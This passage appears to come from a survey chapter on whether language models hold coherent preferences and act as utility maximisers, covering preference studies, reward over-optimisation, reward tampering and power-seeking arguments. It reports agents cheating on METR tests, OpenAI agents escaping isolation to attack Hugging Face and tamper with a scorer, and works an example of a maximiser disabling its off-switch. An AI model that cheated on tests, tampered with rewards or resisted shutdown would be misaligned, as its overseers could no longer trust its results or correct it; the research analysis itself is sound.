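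These scores come from answers averaged over both orders. Two other tests went less well. In the first, both options were the same investment. A score of 1 means the model split its choices evenly, and 0 means it always chose the same letter. In the second, the researchers added a third investment that was worse than the first two in both respects. A score of 1 means this didn't change the odds between the original two.

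| Model | Identical options | Irrelevant third option | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.968 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.857 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |

Always picking the same letter does no harm when the options are identical, and the result supports the idea that position settles a choice when nothing else does. The effect of the third option is a more serious problem. A score of 0.301 means that an investment that nobody should want changed the odds by a factor of about 5.6. The models' rankings of investments were therefore fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences, which the Thurstonian model uses to calculate utilities, was not.

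Within this format, the models did have recognisable attitudes to risk. The study fitted the utility function

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in per cent, and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve values of β were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose a safe investment has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while a risky one has 10% and 30%. Qwen's function gives them 4.6 and 6.9, and Ministral's gives them 3.6 and −1.4. A person who let a model choose without specifying an attitude to risk would get the risky investment from Qwen and the safe one from Ministral.

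Averaging over orders also can't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then chooses it.

### Graded variations of the same outcome

In a later study, *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) improved outcomes step by step to test whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. They took outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. People reviewed the versions, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a clear improvement. The researchers kept 100 of these "ladders", each with seven steps. A ladder about press freedom, for instance, might run from a country that tolerates one independent newspaper to a country whose laws protect every journalist.

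They then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question ten times in each order. If a model prefers step 5 to step 4, it should choose step 5 over an unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses step 4. A ladder passes against an outcome if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. A ladder with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth were 48%.

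On average, ladders passed 59.5% of the time. The table shows the pass rate for models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

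Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, contrary to the effect of size that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Results were best for statements about life and species and worst for those about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree more in their writing.

The models understood the ladders, since they chose the better step 97.3% of the time on average when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly. So a model may prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to an unrelated outcome, and that outcome to step 5, which is a cycle that can't come from one utility function.

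Ajayi and colleagues call their measure deliberately unforgiving, and it can mislead in both directions. A fall from 95% to 90% counts as a failure even though the model still nearly always makes the same choice, while a ladder passes if its win rate doesn't change. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average win rates were also notably flat, so it probably passed some tests because the improvements had little effect on its choices. The base version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of the time, yet its choices showed a clear upward trend in 87.4% of comparisons. Across all models, a smooth rising curve fitted the win rates well, and the step also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

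The results conflict less with *Utility Engineering* than the pass rates suggest. Three outcomes picked from a varied list usually differ a lot in value, so even a rough ranking will rarely produce a cycle. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are close in value, so small inconsistencies matter more. The models seem to have a good general ranking of outcomes but unreliable preferences between similar ones.

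### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might affect only the answers used to measure it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by offering models outcomes they preferred in return for good work.

They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes involved political policies and saving lives from different religions, countries and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

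The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which of the two entries was better, without seeing the offers. If the preferred outcomes had motivated the models, the entries written for those outcomes should have won well over half the time.

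In separate comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman added a plain request for effort, called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and offered a harmful outcome instead of none. The table shows how often the entry written under the first condition in each comparison won. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant summaries | Failure reports | Translations | All tasks | Interval |
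|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred one | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for effort or none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the entries in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while asking for effort made a clear difference in 25. This shows that the models could write better entries and that the judges could recognise them. An offer to save 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake, and larger gaps in utility had no more effect than small ones. The result for essays was the same when the models could reason first.

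One objection is that a model that wanted an outcome would still have no reason to try harder if it thought the competition was fictional or didn't expect extra effort to affect who won. The models did worse work when told that a win would pay for something harmful, so they evidently didn't ignore the offers, which partly answers the objection. But developers train models not to help with harmful causes, so the wording alone may have triggered this response, whether or not the models believed the offer.

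The experiment is good evidence that these preferences don't work as incentives in ordinary writing tasks. It did not include the most capable models of 2026, and it leaves open whether preferences affect decisions more directly. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues that found some effects on decisions. The models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This pattern makes sense if preferences matter mainly when the task is itself a choice between outcomes, such as recommending a charity, rather than a task like polishing a translation.

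### Predicting play in social dilemmas

Games offer a test between these extremes, because each move is a choice whose outcome also depends on other players. In social dilemmas, what is best for each player conflicts with what is best for the group. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used three such games, about contributing to a public good, avoiding a shared risk, and using a common resource.

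They compared play in these games with answers to 15 standard tests of social preferences. Such tests usually isolate one motive at a time. Cook and colleagues (2026), for example, estimated models' dislike of inequality from tasks in which one player decides how to divide a payoff, and their patience from a simulated job search. In a social dilemma, a player has to weigh its dislike of inequality, its own payoff and the state of the environment all at once, and the first may conflict with the other two.

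A move in a game is also harder to interpret. A player may cooperate because it cares about the other player or because it expects cooperation in return, and a player who seems selfish may have failed to think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore fitted two sets of parameters together. The first set describes a utility function over the player's payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The second describes how the player falls short of maximising that function, for example by giving less weight to later rounds, looking only one step ahead, repeating its last move, or occasionally choosing at random.

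The preferences from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played. However, a model of behaviour fitted to one game could still partly predict play in the other two, suggesting that something stable about the models' choices carried over between games. The researchers instructed the language models to play 24 character profiles with different priorities, so these results are about the characters as much as the language models themselves. The characters' inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, with differences between models and games.

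### Costs inferred from medical decisions

One can also fit a utility function to the very decisions one wants to predict. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four medical problems, including heart disease and fever in children. They asked each model for the probability p that a patient had a condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. The expected costs are

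diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed case

defer: cost of deferring

Suppose the condition has a probability p of 0.1, and the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed case and 0.4 for deferring. The expected penalty is 0.9 for diagnosing the condition, 0.5 for ruling it out and 0.4 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for a missed case were only 2, ruling the condition out would be best, with an expected penalty of 0.2. The researchers estimated each model's penalties by finding the values that made its decisions most probable, allowing for some randomness. They also asked the models to state their penalties directly.

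The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given the costs it stated, and how often it was the best one given the costs inferred from its decisions. For the last column, the researchers put the model's own probability estimate in the prompt and inferred the costs again.

| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
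| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities predicted their decisions poorly, often exaggerating the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm. The inferred costs predicted them much better, but in some settings prediction was too easy because the models almost always deferred. A near-zero cost of deferring would explain that behaviour, but so would a rule to defer without weighing anything.

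The last column also shows a less encouraging result. Including a model's own estimate in the prompt should give it no new information, but doing so changed the costs that fitted its decisions. The models deferred less, as though deferring had a higher cost. A maximiser with one fixed utility function would have kept the same costs.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but some undershot or overshot the target, and some moved the wrong way. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. The researchers then predicted how much each instruction would improve the decisions if the model adopted the new costs and kept its probabilities. These predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. This is a modest success for the utility function, which predicted the effect of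 a change before the researchers made it. Similar predictions failed for prompts that supplied the true probabilities, with a correlation of −0.26, apparently because those prompts also changed the costs.

### How far the fitted utilities can be trusted

There is good evidence that models choose consistently within one format when the outcomes are far apart and researchers average over the order of the options. The evidence is much weaker for similar outcomes and for the strength of preferences. Models are only partly consistent across formats. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* named their top-ranked option in most free-text answers, but other models misdescribed the trade-offs behind their decisions, and standard tests did not reliably predict how models played games.

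The claim that language models' preferences influence their behaviour has the least support. Preferences may affect advice and refusals, but there is no good evidence that current models work towards the outcomes they choose in questionnaires. Utilities fitted to forced choices don't reliably predict what a model does elsewhere, so they don't show that it is an approximate utility maximiser. A utility function fitted in the setting where the model will act predicts its behaviour better, though a change to the prompt can still make the function inaccurate.

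Unwanted preferences in a questionnaire can matter even if the model has no motive to act on them. If a model ranks lives in one country above lives in another, a wrapper like DeLLMa will build that ranking into its utility function and act on it.

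## How maximisation exploits errors in the score

A wrapper that picks the action with the highest expected utility has to rely on estimates, and some of them will be too high. It is more likely to pick an action whose utility is overestimated, so its choices tend to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if the estimates are right on average.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three actions all have a true utility of 0, and the wrapper's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The wrapper chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it overestimates the utility of its choice by 0.85 on average. With 30 actions, the average overestimate is about 2, according to a textbook passage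 quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The general proof is short. Let V be an action's estimate and μ its true utility, and let c be the action the wrapper chooses and b the one that is really best. The wrapper chose c because its estimate was the highest, so V(c) is at least V(b). On average V(b) equals μ(b), which is at least μ(c). Hence

E[V(c)] ≥ μ(b) ≥ E[μ(c)]

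and the wrapper's prediction is too high on average unless the errors never affect its choice.

We can also limit how large the effect gets. Let M be the largest of n normal errors with standard deviation σ. For any positive t,

exp(t × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ n × exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and choosing the t that minimises the bound gives E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n). The bound is 1.5σ for three actions, 2.6σ for 30 and 5.3σ for a million, so the overestimate grows only slowly as the number of actions increases.

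The curse matters less when the actions' true utilities differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting figures from their original paper, calculated the effect for three actions with evenly spaced true utilities. The gaps and disappointments below are in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring utilities | Average disappointment | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
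| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The standard remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, using Bayes' rule. If true utilities have mean m and variance v, and the errors have variance s², the corrected estimate is

m + (V − m) × v / (v + s²)

For example, if replies average 5 and the two variances are equal, a predicted score of 9 becomes 7. When every estimate is equally reliable, this correction lowers the top reply's predicted score but doesn't change which reply the wrapper chooses. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the choice can change. A commenter on the forum post imagined choosing among ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields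 45 coins instead of 50.

A language model's predictions are probably least reliable for unusual replies, so a wrapper should discount those predictions most. But someone has to supply the prior and the size of the errors, and other commenters doubted that there is an obvious way to do so.

### When a higher score means a worse reply

When the estimates are equally reliable, the maximiser's choice tends to be worth less than its score, but it is still the best choice available. Maximising does real harm when the worst errors are among the highest scores. Suppose that in the running example, replies A and B are worth the predicted 5 and 6, but reply C merely flatters the user and is worth 1 instead of the predicted 9. The table uses the policies from the section on training, where a smaller β means a weaker KL penalty.

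| Policy | Average predicted score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| β = 2 | 6.28 | 4.28 |
| Best of four | 6.32 | 4.83 |
| β = 1 | 7.82 | 2.51 |
| β = 0.5 | 8.94 | 1.08 |
| Maximiser | 9.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, any training towards the predicted score makes the assistant worse. If C were rarer, a little training would help. Suppose the base model sends C once in a thousand replies and B 29.9% of the time. With β = 2, the average true worth rises from 5.30 to 5.39 because the assistant sends B more often. It is still 5.38 with β = 1, but falls to 3.35 with β = 0.5, when C becomes the most common reply. The predicted score keeps rising as β falls, so a designer who watched only that score would miss the drop in true worth.

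### Measuring over-optimisation

Real reward models produce the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

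The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. By these formulas, the gains in gold score from best-of-n fall to zero at four times the divergence where that score peaks, and those from reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 replies, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

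Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which holds for ordinary answers but not for extremely long ones. Random noise of the kind in the optimiser's curse can't explain the fall. According to the correction formula above, a higher estimate still means a higher true value on average, although the true value rises by less than the estimate.

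Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not help. Rewarding randomness instead of closeness to the starting model didn't prevent over-optimisation either. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), models of three sizes quickly over-optimised, however large the bonus for randomness, at a learning rate where a KL constraint works well. Each result comes from a single training run.

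### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

How well a KL penalty works depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true utility plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose one reply in a million mistakenly gets a score of one million. A policy that sends this reply once in a thousand messages, and otherwise copies the base model, raises its average score by about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.006 nats, so the penalty is very small, and the user gets no benefit from the higher score.

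Suppose a reply has error x, and a policy sends it with a small probability a, while the base model sends it with a much smaller probability q. The policy gains about a × x in score and adds about a × ln(a/q) to the divergence. If q shrinks like 1/x³, then ln(1/q) is 3 ln x, which is much smaller than x when x is large. If q shrinks like exp(−x²/2), as with normal errors, then ln(1/q) is x²/2, which soon exceeds x, so large errors add more to the divergence than to the score.

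Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the base model, yet are no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty on divergence raises true utility without limit, provided that true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

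Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring text found little to exploit in one of them. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those models, but they warn that errors are probably not independent of utility, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. They also point out that training may not find the policies in their proof.

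A score with a maximum of 10 rules out unlimited errors, but in the running example it doesn't prevent the fall from 5.05 to 1. C scores high and is worth little for the same reason, which is that it flatters, so the error and the true worth are not independent.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The newest measurements concern how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the problem as choosing the best of many normally distributed rewards with the help of M comparisons. If σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and K is the permitted KL divergence, the average gain in true reward is at most

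σ√(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The proof uses the same steps as the limit on the optimiser's curse above, this time with the number of replies that appear in the comparisons.

With p = 1, the second term is 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million. A thousand times as much data therefore less than doubles the useful divergence and raises the largest possible gain only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A developer who sets K below the limit gives up some improvement, but if K is above it, the policy may start to exploit the reward model's errors.

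Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Formulas of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-n and adjusted policies. The result suggests that collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make strong optimisation safe. However, the gold score again came from a model, so the experiment leaves out any mistakes that people make.

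### Simulated raters and real ones

Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that gap. Human raters may prefer an answer that only appears good, as in an earlier experiment where a robot hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. An agent can therefore exploit errors in predicting the rater's score or in the rater's own judgement. Suppose we add a fourth reply, D, made of odd symbols that happen to confuse the predictor.

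| Reply | Simulated rater's score | Real rater's score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the simulated score sends D, and one that maximises the real score sends C, but the designer wanted B. Comparing predictions with real ratings would reveal the problem with D but not the problem with C.

Christopher King's search agent maximises the simulated score. The real rating has no effect on the search, so the agent gains nothing by changing that rating afterwards. This protection weakens if the developers retrain the predictor on real ratings, because replies that win undeservedly high ratings will then get higher predictions. It also weakens if the agent can run code, because the search may find a plan that writes a 10 into the ratings database, and the model will correctly predict a recorded score of 10.

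### The argument that an agent would interfere with its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for plans of this kind if it had to learn its goal from rewards. An example would be an assistant whose reward is the customer's score, as recorded in a database.

1. The rewards so far fit at least two goals, which are satisfying customers and having high numbers in the database. Whenever a customer was satisfied, the number was also high.
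2. The goals differ only if something changes the number without satisfying the customer. An agent that plans ahead can see that trying this would reveal which goal counts.
3. If the agent changes the number, it receives the changed number as its reward. This supports the second goal, and no later observation can refute it.
4. The agent then does best by controlling the number, and by preventing anyone from changing it back.

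The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the second goal is unlikely. Suppose it averages 6 from honest work and thinks there is a 10% chance that the recorded number is what counts, in which case it could get 10 every time by tampering. Over 1,000 conversations, one test has an expected gain of 400 (0.1 × 4 × 1,000) and an expected loss of 5.4 (0.9 × 6). An agent that cares about only one conversation would expect 1 from tampering and 6 from honest work, so it wouldn't run the test.

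According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the paper concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. This conclusion depends on conditions that a language model in a wrapper only partly meets.

| Assumption | Language model in a wrapper |
|---|---|
| The agent learns its goal from rewards | Yes, if it predicts total reward from records; no, if a person wrote the utility function |
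| It doesn't strongly favour the intended goal from the start | Unclear, since its training text explains what ratings are for |
| It experiments to find out what its goal is | Usually not, because it explores only in simulation |
| It plans far enough ahead for a test to pay off | In King's design, only to the end of the conversation |
| Its actions can affect the source of the reward | Yes, if it can run code with the right access; otherwise only by persuading people |
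| It can defeat people who try to stop it | Nobody has shown this |

The assumption about actions is the easiest to change by accident. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that it fails for a system that can take only a few actions, but that internet access could make many more available.

Turner objects that a model trained on rewards need not pursue reward, but this doesn't apply to a wrapper built to maximise predicted reward. The assumption about the intended goal seems weaker for language models than for an agent that starts with no knowledge. The millions of reviews in a language model's training data are good evidence that a rating is about the service. That evidence helps only if the wrapper's utility function refers to the service rather than the recorded number.

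*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes a design that removes part of the incentive to tamper. The agent judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function. If the current function values satisfied customers, a plan to replace it with one that always returns 10 scores badly because it satisfies no customers. A wrapper with a fixed utility function in its code already works this way. But the design doesn't correct a function that measures the wrong thing. If the current function reads the database, a plan to write a 10 there still scores well.

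Cohen and colleagues discuss other remedies, including short planning horizons, imitation of people and quantilisation, and raise concerns about each. Their argument is a good reason not to give a long-term planner a goal defined by a signal it can interfere with. It is weaker as a prediction about current language models, because most of them choose actions without calculating future reward.

### Runaway behaviour in long tasks

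Experiments and incidents show how language agents behave, but similar behaviour can come from maximisation or from a learned habit. A maximiser should change its behaviour when its actions start to lower its score, whereas a habit may continue.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran four simple simulations in *BioBlue* with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one simulation, the model had to keep two levels close to a target for 100 steps by choosing how much to add to each. It saw its past actions and rewards at every step. Adding more earned a small reward, but a level far from its target brought a penalty of ten points per unit.

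The models often did well for a while and then pushed one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both levels correctly for about 40 steps but finished with one of them 227 units too high. In another, it raised the amount it added by five at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 units to a level already more than 10,000 too high. That action earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of about 110,000.

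The models were not maximising their reward in these failures, since doing nothing would have scored far better, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to runaway optimisers. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that the models copied the pattern of their own earlier actions. This fits the steady increase by fives, an easy sequence to continue. Both models also mostly succeeded when there was only one level to control, so they understood that more is not always better. A learned habit explains the results better than maximisation does. The study doesn't report how often the failures occurred, and it didn't test newer models.

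### Cheating on tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clearer attempts to raise a score when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or to use a forbidden method instead of solving the task. On METR's standard setup, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model so far. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

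The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

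METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The model found different exploits for different tasks, so it wasn't just repeating one trick. But training that rewarded passing tests by any means could have taught it a general habit of looking for exploits. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. Showing that the model was maximising its score would require changing what earns points and seeing whether its behaviour changed, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders.

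### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

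Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. They soon worked out the answers that the automated scorer expected, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them, so they tried to deceive or tamper with it. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly intended to reveal how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not included such a check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

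The agents gathered information, divided up the work and changed their plans according to what they believed about the scorer. This is much stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the runaway experiments provide. A fixed habit of cheating in one way wouldn't explain it, though training may well have taught the agents to care about passing.

It doesn't show that each agent maximised its own score, because some ran experiments that helped the others but risked failing their own task. The agents also already took passing as their goal, unlike the one in Cohen and colleagues' argument, which interferes with the scorer to find out what its goal is.

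The attack was unusually large, but agents have cheated or escaped restrictions before. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results when it called for independent investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. We can't infer from this count how often agents behave this way, or how many of them were pursuing a score.

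## Why a capable maximiser might seek power or resist shutdown

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in because they were trying to pass a test. Some researchers expect capable maximisers to go much further and seek power or resist shutdown, because money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal.

### The argument from instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement, self-preservation and keeping one's current goals among them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds acquiring resources and getting other agents to do what one wants. The usual example is Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching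 robot. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody told it to value survival.

Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can't rely on a very intelligent agent to see that its goal is foolish and drop it. And if its instrumental goals include acquiring resources that people need, it may conflict with people whatever its final goal is.

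Suppose an assistant's utility is its total score across this month's conversations. If it runs all month, it expects to handle 1,000 conversations with an average score of 6, but there is a 10% chance that the operator will switch it off halfway through. Allowing for that chance, it expects 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 500 = 950 conversations and a total score of 5,700. If it could disable the switch with certainty and without losing any points, it would expect 6,000. A maximiser would therefore disable the switch to gain 300 points.

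Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both separate two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that having power would help an agent and that the agent will pursue it. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, yet he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, if the operator would shut the assistant down at once after a failed attempt to disable the switch, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 5,700/6,000 = 95%.

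### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The formal version of the argument concerns the share of possible goals that would make an agent avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, one by shutting down and three by staying on. If we draw the four utilities independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so three quarters of the utility functions favour staying on. With 999 states available to an agent that stays on, the share is 99.9%.

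*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results of this kind. It considers agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. A state's power is roughly the reward an agent can get from there by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that leads nowhere else has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three places, the power is 3/4.

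By "most reward functions", Turner and colleagues mean that, for any set of rewards, most ways of assigning them to states favour keeping options open. Suppose the rewards for our four states are 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these, and a state that requires staying on gets it in the other 18. The results therefore don't depend on rewards being drawn at random.

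The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state that they can never leave, and shutdown is usually such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't have this tendency.

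Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover optimal agents that see the full state of a finite environment, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. The theorems also don't establish when an agent that seeks power would take it away from others. Nor do people assign rewards to states at random, as AI designers usually try to specify good ones, though Turner and colleagues think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

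In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument with fewer assumptions. He considers expected utility maximisers with any utility function over final outcomes, and treats every way of assigning the same utilities to those outcomes as equally likely. He concludes that power is a common instrumental goal, but that this often doesn't help us predict an agent's choices. Suppose one action lets the agent choose later between outcomes A and B, and another lets it choose between C and D. We can't say which action gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A third action that lets it choose among all four is at least as good as the other two under every utility function. Tarsney therefore argues that the argument is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

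### Whether random goals favour survival

Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but finds less support for Bostrom's conclusion. He argues that an ideally rational agent would choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or allow more choices later more often than if it chose at random. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. For example, if an agent wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay it.

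The four-state case agrees with this, because most utility functions favour staying on there only because it offers more choices. If staying on instead led to a single fixed job, while an agent that shut down could first choose which of three projects inherited its budget, three quarters of utility functions would favour shutting down. Gallow also says, in a reply to comments, that two of his tendencies can conflict, since an action that allows more choices later usually leaves more to chance. He doesn't know which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision.

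The claim that agents tend to preserve their goals is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to.

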